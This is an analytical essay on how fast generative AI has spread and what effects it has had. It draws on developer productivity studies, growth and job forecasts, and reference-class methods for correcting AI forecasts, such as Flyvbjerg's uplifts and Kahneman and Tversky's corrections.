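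Nobody seems to have published a prediction in 2022 of how many workers would use chatbots in 2026, but older technologies suggest what one might have expected. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the survey behind the Harvard tracker, compared adoption rates by counting from each technology's first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC in 1981 for the personal computer and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. In late 2024 they found that people had taken up generative AI at work as fast as the personal computer, and that overall they had adopted it faster than either the computer or the internet.

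The gap has since widened. According to Harvard University, computers took about 12 years to reach about 44 per cent of workers, and generative AI took a third of that time. A forecaster using the computer as the reference class would have expected generative AI to reach that level around 2034. It did so in 2026, a signed timing error of about −8 years.

The comparison favours AI in two ways. An office computer cost thousands of dollars in the 1980s, whereas people could use a chatbot for free on phones they already owned. Office workers who had a computer also typically used it for much of the day, so AI's lead would probably be smaller if the 12 years were the time computers took to reach 5 per cent of working hours. Still, a forecaster who assumed that all new technologies spread as slowly as older ones would have predicted AI's spread too late.

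### Productivity in software

Much of the best evidence on productivity comes from programmers, who took up AI early and whose work leaves detailed records. In the first half of 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

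This is a clear case of people expecting too much too soon from a tool they already had. The case is narrow, though, because the developers knew their code so well that AI could add less. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4 per cent less for new recruits (METR, 2026). Both estimates could be due to chance, since their uncertainty ranges run from large savings to tasks taking 9 per cent longer.

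METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving is larger than the one it measured. If the 18 per cent saving is roughly right, the developers' original forecast of 24 per cent was wrong when they made it but close to right about a year later.

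#### A doubling in ten months

Companies have also set targets with deadlines. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. He measured output in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company came close to its target in the tenth month, two months before the deadline.

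The order changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. That leaves part of the doubling to be explained by other causes. At most a fifth of the gain came from people working on more days. The new pull requests were also larger than the old ones, so developers had not simply cut the same work into smaller pieces.

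Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable setting because it paid for unlimited AI use, so the gain is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

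#### From code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased how much code developers wrote more than how much software they released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 per cent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent.

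Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as checking code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

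The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2.8, as commits did, output rises by 24 per cent. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent. Better AI would therefore add almost nothing if it only wrote more code, but it could add a great deal if it took over the checking.

Users gained even less than the release figures suggest. Developers released more new applications on the main app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra applications are poor or people take time to find them, and we can't tell which from the data.

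Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same obstacle in records from 718 companies. AI agents increased code output by 30 per cent, but the number of completed pieces of work rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. An increase of more than 12 per cent was unlikely. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more code back for changes.

These results resemble the early history of the electric motor in factories, where installing the motors was only part of the job. But software firms may adapt faster than factory owners did, because they don't have to put up new buildings.

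### Growth

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, from Goldman Sachs and the economist Daron Acemoglu, differ greatly in size. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. They said the timing was hard to predict.

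Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecast a measurable effect from 2027 and a boost to annual growth of 0.4 percentage points by 2034. Before 2027, the boost would be no more than 0.1 points, according to The National (2023).

Acemoglu expected much less. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024, estimates the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying two numbers:

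gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks over ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 per cent, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent for the whole decade. He treats this as an upper limit on the productivity gain, but expects output to rise a little more because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range for GDP growth as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years.

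Workers' reports suggest that Acemoglu was too cautious. They say AI already saves them 2.1 per cent of all working hours. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of output, so a saving of that size would cut total costs by about 1.1 per cent. After two or three years, this is already more than his figure for the whole decade.

The reports may be wrong, however. Developers in METR's study thought AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had increased it by about as much. Workers may also take some of the saved time as longer breaks, which would not raise output. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity at their firms over the past three years.

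Official statistics can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity as much as expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the figure to 2.4 per cent. That revision of 0.3 percentage points was three times as large as the most that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add before 2027.

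If workers reported their time savings accurately and used all the saved time productively, AI would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth between late 2024 and mid-2026. Goldman Sachs would then also have been too cautious. But productivity figures fluctuate so much that an effect of that size could easily go undetected.

American output per hour has risen by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. AI is not an obvious cause, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and 2.3 per cent is almost the same as the average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest in six years. One quarter is weak evidence, but a few more like it would make Acemoglu's forecast hard to defend.

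The date of 2027 can also be checked. Goldman Sachs noted that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, showed up in national statistics once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. In the Census Bureau's survey, adoption of AI rose from 17.3 per cent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. It would reach half of firms in the autumn of 2029 if it kept rising in a straight line, or around the end of 2028 if it followed an S-curve that eventually included every firm. Either way, 2027 would be a year or two early. The executives' answers, however, imply that more than half of firms had adopted AI some time ago.

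### Jobs

Hatzius and colleagues also estimated in 2023 that generative AI exposed the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, this is an estimate of what AI could do, with no date given. They thought AI might replace the workers in about 7 per cent of US jobs, help workers in 63 per cent and have no effect on the other 30 per cent.

Most firms report that AI has not changed their total employment so far. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses about its effect over the previous six months, and Tabarrok compares the answers.

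| Effect on employment in the past six months | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

AI use spread a good deal between the two surveys, but the share of firms reporting any effect fell slightly. Large and small firms gave similar answers. Chen and Stratton found no effect of AI agents on total employment at the software-producing companies they studied, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. For the number of engineers, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a large loss remains possible.

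Averages like these can hide losses among particular groups. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not lose ground. The finding is consistent with firms no longer hiring beginners, which a manager may not describe as AI reducing employment. Critics point out that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so beginners might have struggled to find work even without AI.

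The deadlines for some warnings have not yet passed. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest.

Executives have been more cautious, and their short-term forecasts have so far been accurate. Goldman Sachs reported in 2023 that businesses surveyed mostly expected small effects on activity and hiring over the next one to three years, and much larger ones after that. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues now also expect small effects, with AI raising productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and cutting employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent, and both forecasts can be checked in 2029.

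### Second-order effects

Second-order effects are now visible in several places, including arXiv, the preprint server where scientists post papers before journals accept them. AI's direct effect was to make papers quicker to write. Researchers responded by submitting more, and monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The moderators could not keep up, so on 1 October the server limited each person to two papers a month. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose again in October.

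Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new books released on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell (cited in Demirer et al.).

The table sets seven such effects beside an earlier prediction and judges whether anyone foresaw them.

| Effect | Earlier prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers send arXiv so many papers that it limits them | 2018 report on malicious uses of AI: attackers could swamp information channels with noise | Missed, because the flood came from ordinary authors |
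| American voters oppose data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, November 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025: a protest by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, with many afraid for their jobs | Partly foreseen, with the wrong grievance |
| Hurried repairs of flaws that AI has found cause computer outages | The same 2018 report: AI will help attackers find flaws | Missed, though the report foresaw the attacks |
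| Some people rely emotionally on chatbots | Firschein and colleagues' panel, 1973: machines provide companionship and may reduce contact between people | Foreseen, with no size given |
| Code reviewers cannot keep up with AI | Economists, by 2019: tasks that people still do will limit the gains from automation | Foreseen in general terms |
| Workers' share of American output falls to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Acemoglu, 2024: AI will widen the gap between income from capital and from labour | Right direction, but AI's part is unknown |
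| More Americans call technology the country's most important problem | AI Digest's 2025 survey: a much larger rise by the end of that year | Foreseen at the wrong size, too large |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. One could say that *AI 2027* missed this, or that it was right to expect Americans to turn against AI companies in late 2026 and wrong only about the reason. The protest it described was more dramatic than the local votes, but the votes have more power to slow the industry.

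The link between patching and outages is the least certain. A string of failures in November 2026 hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American air traffic system, among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching, but no other outage has an official explanation of this kind.

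It is easier to confirm that some people rely emotionally on AI than to measure how many do. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million of roughly 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

It is hard to tell how much AI has affected workers' share of American output, which had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT appeared. Acemoglu's prediction may come true even if AI has little to do with it.

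#### How hindsight shapes the list

Hindsight and recent news coverage bias such a list. The papers, the votes and the outages were all in the news in October and November 2026. A list written in 2024 would have had more about faked photographs, and one written in 2035 may omit the arXiv limit and include something that nobody has noticed yet. Quarrels and breakdowns are also more likely to make the news, so if AI has made a few million people better at cooking or at handling disputes with their landlords, the list misses that effect.

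Strange events also attract attention, and they are the ones nobody predicted. Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has had to ask firms about their use of "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order changed the government's name for AI. Willison points out that the new wording might affect the survey. Surely no forecaster foresaw this government response to AI, so including it in the table would add one more miss. Most people would leave it out as unimportant, but they would be judging that after the fact.

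Searching for earlier predictions has the opposite effect. People have written so much about AI since the 1950s that a determined searcher can find a sentence resembling almost any outcome. The 1973 panel's remark about companionship looks impressive today partly because it was one item in a long list, and some of the others did not happen. A reader in 1973 could not have known that this was the item to worry about.

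The table starts from effects visible in 2026, so it also leaves out false alarms. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most serious global risk for the next two years, with elections due in dozens of countries. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked for cases in which AI-made falsehoods had measurably changed the result of an election that year and found none. The second-order effect the experts had predicted did not occur at the scale they feared.

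## Whether AI forecasts should be adjusted in opposite directions

If the speed claim and the consequence claim are both true, AI forecasts can be corrected by assuming that people will adopt the technology later than predicted and that it will change society more. Recent underestimates of what AI can do suggest also expecting new capabilities sooner. Deciding how far to adjust a forecast requires a record of past errors. Psychologists and transport planners developed methods for using such records long before anyone wanted to correct AI forecasts.

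### Learning a correction from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case being forecast, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

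Kahneman and Tversky proposed a remedy in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the range of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 8,800. If she had expected only 1,000, the same formula would have raised her estimate to 2,200. The formula therefore makes forecasts less extreme without favouring high or low ones.

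Correcting a bias, by contrast, moves every forecast the same way. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

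Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned this idea into a procedure for the British government. He used the cost overruns of completed transport projects to work out how much a planner should add to a new budget. From August 2004, local authorities seeking national money for large transport projects had to add these uplifts.

| Type of project | Projects in the reference class | Uplift for an even chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
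|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

The first project to receive the uplifts was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including their own allowance for overruns. Consultants applied the rail uplifts to the basic cost of £255 million and calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, or £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. Edinburgh never built that line as planned. The route it opened in 2014, which combined parts of two planned lines, cost about £776 million, so the uplifts were probably too small.

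Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, also publishes uplifts for equipment and development projects, which include software and "leading edge" work. Its *Optimism Bias* recommends adding up to 54 per cent to the estimated duration and up to 200 per cent to the estimated capital cost. A project estimated at three years would then be expected to take up to 4.6 years. The duration uplift covers the time an organisation takes to finish a project, so it doesn't indicate how long the public takes to start using the result.

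HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and durations and to lower their estimates of benefits. The advice about benefits is the opposite of what the consequence claim suggests, but both could be right. The benefits in a business case are the ones a project's supporters hope for, whereas the consequence claim is largely about effects that nobody wrote down.

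### Dividing an AI forecast into three parts

A forecast that AI will transform law firms within five years combines forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work, how long it will then take to be widely used, and what will change as a result. Forecasters can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so each needs its own correction.

The lag can be measured only if the forecaster says where it starts and ends. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" that starts when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it does half of them. Starting from a high test score instead would make the lag look longer, because developers may still have to make the system reliable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the tasks easiest to measure with benchmarks are the least likely to resemble complex professional work.

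Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do a task in two years and to be widely used for it three years after that. An analyst thinks capability forecasts have been too slow, so she moves the first date to one year from now. She also thinks forecasters underestimate the lag, so she doubles it to six years. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has found that doubling is the right correction.

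| Forecast | Years until the capability | Lag (years) | Years until wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier capability only | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Longer lag only | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both corrections | 1 | 6 | 7 |

One correction removes a year and the other adds three, so they partly cancel. They would cancel completely if she lengthened the lag by only a third. A reader who doubled the whole forecast without knowing its separate parts would expect wide use in ten years.

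The two corrections can also overlap. Suppose law firms will not use an AI system until a regulator issues rules in year five. If the system can do the work in year one, instead of year two as forecast, the lag before wide use is four years instead of three, but the date of wide use does not change. The lag forecast was too short only because the capability forecast was too late. An analyst should therefore estimate both corrections from the same past cases. If she takes one from recent AI tests and the other from the history of electricity, she may add a delay that has nothing to do with how slowly people adopt AI.

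### How little four technologies can show

Imagine that forecasts of how soon four past technologies would spread had signed timing errors of +9.5, +3.5, +1.5 and −2.5 years. These numbers are also illustrative. The average delay is 3 years and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the errors are, is 5 years. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be from the true one by chance, is

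5 / √4 = 2.5 years

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the average delay runs from about −5 to +11 years, so these four cases are compatible with forecasts being much too early or too late on average. Leaving out the technology with the longest delay reduces the average to 0.8 years. The error for a fifth technology is even harder to predict, because individual technologies vary around an average that is itself uncertain. The standard deviation of that error is about 5.6 years (√(5² + 2.5²)).

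If the variation stayed the same, an analyst would need more than a dozen such cases to be reasonably confident that the true average was above zero. The cases would also have to be independent, and the technologies people usually study are not. For example, computers, the internet and mobile phones all depended on cheaper chips. Flyvbjerg had much better data, covering 172 roads whose costs overran by about 20 per cent on average. The standard deviation was about 30 percentage points, so the standard error is only a little over 2 points.

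A careful analyst would apply only part of the average delay. Suppose that, before seeing the four cases, she thought a general bias in either direction was possible and gave her guess of zero a standard deviation of b years. The share of the observed delay that she should apply is

b² / (b² + 2.5²)

If b is also 2.5, the share is a half, so she should add 1.5 years to a new forecast instead of 3.

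The real errors vary even more than the invented ones. Baran's panel forecast home information services about 15 years too early, and AT&T forecast mobile phones about 13 years too late. These errors average +1 year, which would be a poor guide to either case.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that long-range forecasts, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, always lack directly relevant past cases. They suggested switching to a quantity that is easier to compare across cases. For example, development projects for different technologies are easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by cost. For AI, one could ask how late adoption forecasts usually are instead of how long technologies usually take to spread. The debate about AI's spread is mostly about how long technologies take, so settling it would not show how far to adjust a particular forecast.

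### The argument for slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products as separate processes with their own speeds. They see limits on speed at every stage; users have to learn, organisations have to change their structures, and governments may have to change laws. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because better AI does not remove most of these limits.

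Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature in a day, but that shows only that they have access to it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

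They make a similar point about doctors. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. They cite air traffic control as an institution that is slow to change, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the delay in replacing it is costly.

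In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published work on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it. With Justin Curl, they also argued that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. Their 2025 guide explains that because lawyers compete with one another, clients may gain little if both sides in a dispute use AI to write more.

Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a related argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm says that commentators confuse AI's potential to improve itself with the speed at which businesses will use it. AI could improve at a growing rate while firms continued to adopt it at an ordinary pace.

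### The argument for fast diffusion

One reason to expect AI to spread faster is that most people who want to use a chatbot already own a phone or a computer, whereas a household in 1910 had to pay for wiring before it could use electricity. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies, and that newer technologies have tended to spread faster than older ones. If that trend is real, the average adoption lag for electricity, cars and telephones would overstate the lag for AI.

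AI may require less reorganisation than the electric motor did, because an office worker can paste a document into a chatbot without asking anyone. New firms can also design their work around AI from the start.

The most distinctive argument is that AI can help to deploy itself, for example by connecting old databases, writing training material or answering employees' questions. Suppose that 40 per cent of a three-year lag consists of work that AI can do ten times as fast, and that the rest consists of waiting for approvals and persuading people. The lag becomes

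3 × (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1.9 years

Even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to 1.8 years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the other 60 per cent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that safety concerns will delay the use of advanced AI by decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the argument about equipment. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of buying a computer and a slow internet connection, but now everyone can try a new AI feature at once. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI for something.

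They reject the popular comparison in which ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks are little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. ChatGPT also apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Growth then sped up again, and by October 2025 it had roughly 800 million weekly users. This second burst of growth resembles that of mobile phones in the 1990s.

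Their example of the thinking models also supports their opponents' case. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use a thinking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically. OpenAI had removed a barrier for everyone with one change to a product. But choosing a model is a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital, so the example shows only that developers can remove some barriers this way.

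#### Two lags instead of one

The evidence since 2023 fits a pattern in which people and firms start using AI quickly but reorganise work around it more slowly. Generative AI reached American workers much faster than computers did, but most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing, between November 2025 and January 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it every day.

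Doubling every lag would therefore be a mistake. In the earlier example, an analyst who agreed with this reading might halve the lag to first use, from 3 years to 1.5, and double the lag to reorganisation, from 3 years to 6. If the capability were a year away, people would be using AI widely in two and a half years, and firms would have reorganised around it in seven. The longer lag is still open to doubt, because four years is a short time to judge how fast firms reorganise.

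Firms' forecasts of their own AI adoption a few months ahead may not need correcting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of American firms were using AI that winter and that firms' plans implied 22 per cent within six months. If adoption rose steadily between the Census Bureau's figures for November 2025 and October 2026, it was about 22 per cent in June.

#### Averaging incompatible views

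Some people deal with the disagreement by choosing a forecast halfway between the two sides. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both sides describe what they expect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think AI will radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth, like the growth that followed earlier innovations.

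Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance to a lag of 2 years and a 40 per cent chance to a lag of 20. The average is 9.2 years, which neither side expects, so stating both possibilities with their probabilities is better. Alexander does something similar when he leaves some room for very late dates, after 2045, partly because people such as Narayanan and Kapoor consider them possible.

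Another objection is to using past technologies at all. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is fair, since things as different as gas lighting and a slow epidemic can both spread gradually. But people who reject this reference class need other evidence about the lag, and so far there are only a few years of data on AI itself.

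### Effects that nobody listed

An uplift works for road budgets because the planner has written down a cost, and the actual cost usually turns out higher. It can't correct for an effect the forecaster left out, because there is no figure to multiply. If a forecaster in 1900 didn't foresee that the car would change courtship, tripling the effects she did predict, such as faster journeys, would make her forecast larger but still leave out courtship.

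The sign of the omitted effects is also unknown. Suppose a forecaster lists effects of AI worth +10 in total, on some scale of benefit to society, and knows that her list is incomplete. The effects she left out could be worth +15 or −15, so the true total could be +25 or −5. Doubling her estimate to +20 would assume that the omitted effects also total +10, and she has no evidence for that.

Forecasters can get the direction of social effects wrong even when they foresee the technology well. In 2021, Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting events up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but those about social effects were, on the whole, not even in the right direction. Kokotajlo agreed. This is one essay, but Kokotajlo is one of the most successful forecasters of AI capabilities.

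When a forecaster has named an effect and estimated its size, the estimate can in principle be corrected, as cost forecasts can. The few scored cases show no consistent direction of error. Forecasters overestimated how many jobs the US Postal Service would lose and how much Americans would worry about AI, while Boese underestimated how far the internet would push people to extremes.

HM Treasury's consultants had too little data to say how far the benefits of projects usually fall short, so the Treasury recommended no percentage adjustment for them. Instead, it told officials to work out how far benefits could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile, and then to ask how likely a fall that large was.

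#### Wider ranges

Forecasters can widen the range of outcomes they consider possible. People usually make their ranges too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Telling people to widen their ranges did little good, so they proposed calculating the width:

width for this case = width for the reference class × √(1 − r²)

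If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.4, the range for a new case should be 92 per cent as wide as the range for the whole class. A forecaster with modest knowledge of what AI will do to family life should therefore give a range of effects almost as wide as the one for all comparable technologies. Nobody has measured that wider range, so the formula is mainly a reason to avoid confident forecasts.

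#### Probability for unlisted effects

A wider range helps only with effects that someone has named. A forecaster can set aside some probability for effects that no one has named. Suppose she lists five candidates for the social effect of AI that will matter most by 2040, with probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If she keeps 30 per cent for effects not on her list, she has to multiply each of the five probabilities by 0.7, so a candidate at 40 per cent falls to 28.

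How much of a forecast to reserve for unlisted effects is a guess. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment moved only about half as many failures as they should have to "all other problems", so a forecaster might double her first estimate of the reserve. But the experimenters had deliberately removed the causes those mechanics were missing, whereas nobody knows how many of AI's effects are missing from current lists. The reserve should not make the overall forecast more optimistic or pessimistic, since it doesn't indicate whether the unlisted effects will be good or bad.

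Reserving some probability for effects that nobody has considered changes what people should do. For example, a city buying an AI system could sign a two-year contract instead of a ten-year one. The Treasury calls the method of valuing such flexibility real options analysis. It warns that the method usually requires probability estimates, which can make the results look more precise than they are.

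#### Monitoring

Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of AI cannot be predicted well, and that governments should build institutions able to react quickly. They are adapting the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their system for testing AI agents, to give early warning when agents reach capabilities that could transform an industry.

Such a system would help with the timing of capabilities, but it would not detect second-order effects. To detect those, people would have to watch schools, courts and workplaces, and they might watch the wrong things, because they would choose what to measure from the same incomplete list. General measures, such as complaints to regulators or hospital admissions, can show that something has changed even if nobody predicted what, but they also rise and fall for many other reasons, so they produce false alarms.

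Monitoring is useful only if people can notice an effect and respond before it becomes hard to reverse. Submissions to arXiv roughly doubled over two years before it imposed a limit. That delay was tolerable because arXiv can change its rules in a day. A similar delay would be more serious for children learning to write with AI, because they could not repeat those school years.

### Correcting the same error twice

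Many forecasters already know Amara's law and allow for it. Suppose a forecaster first guesses that AI will be in wide use in five years, and the right correction is to add three. She knows that such guesses tend to be early, so she adds two years and publishes a forecast of seven. A reader who also knows the law adds three more and expects wide use in ten years, two years later than the right answer of eight.

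However, a forecaster who knows about a bias may not have corrected for it enough. Firschein and colleagues were aware of the tendency Amara described when they surveyed AI experts in 1973, but the experts still gave dates that were too early. Kahneman and Tversky compared such biases to visual illusions, which still look real to people who know about them. They also found that when planners allow for delays, the revised estimate usually stays too close to the first one.

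HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how to avoid double correction, using an imaginary construction project with an estimated cost of £100 million. Officials first add the recommended general allowance of 66 per cent. They then identify a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The basic cost rises to £110 million, and the general allowance falls from £66 million to £36 million because it no longer has to cover that risk.

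An AI forecaster could publish her first guess, each allowance she made and the reason for it. If she has already added two years for regulatory approval, a reader can subtract those two years from any general correction for delay. The expert panel's forecasts for AI-discovered drugs already include the ten years or more that approval usually takes, so a reader who doubled the lag would probably count that delay twice.

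The same problem affects capability forecasts. Many of the best-known underestimates date from before 2024, and forecasters have since moved many of their dates earlier. Adjusting a date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for the errors in their 2016 survey would assume that they had learned nothing in between. The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. Moving Silver's dates for AI forecasters earlier would have helped, but *AI 2027* already predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

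Forecasters may also change their forecasts once they know how others will correct them. A company that expects investors to double its time estimates has a reason to halve them. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate misrepresentation by people competing for money, and thinks that better methods alone won't stop the misrepresentation. He recommends making forecasters bear the risk of their errors and having independent bodies check their work.

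### Forecasting an outcome and preparing for it

Flyvbjerg's table has two uplifts for each kind of project because planners have different purposes. A government building many roads can add 15 per cent, since savings on some roads will offset overruns on others. A town building one road and unable to raise more money should add 32 per cent. Both use the same evidence about costs, but an estimate that is too low does more harm to the town.

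In the same way, people can prepare for an early AI capability without expecting one. Suppose a regulator's best estimate is that criminals will widely use AI for a new kind of fraud in seven years, and that she gives a 10 per cent chance to its happening within two. If it happens while banks are unprepared, they will lose £1 billion. A defence would cost £20 million now and halve the loss. The expected saving is

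0.1 × 0.5 × £1,000 million = £50 million

This is more than the defence costs, so she should pay for it. These numbers are also illustrative. She should still tell everyone that her best estimate is seven years, because a bank deciding when to retrain its staff needs that figure. If she said two years to make people take the risk seriously, the bank might retrain its staff five years too soon.

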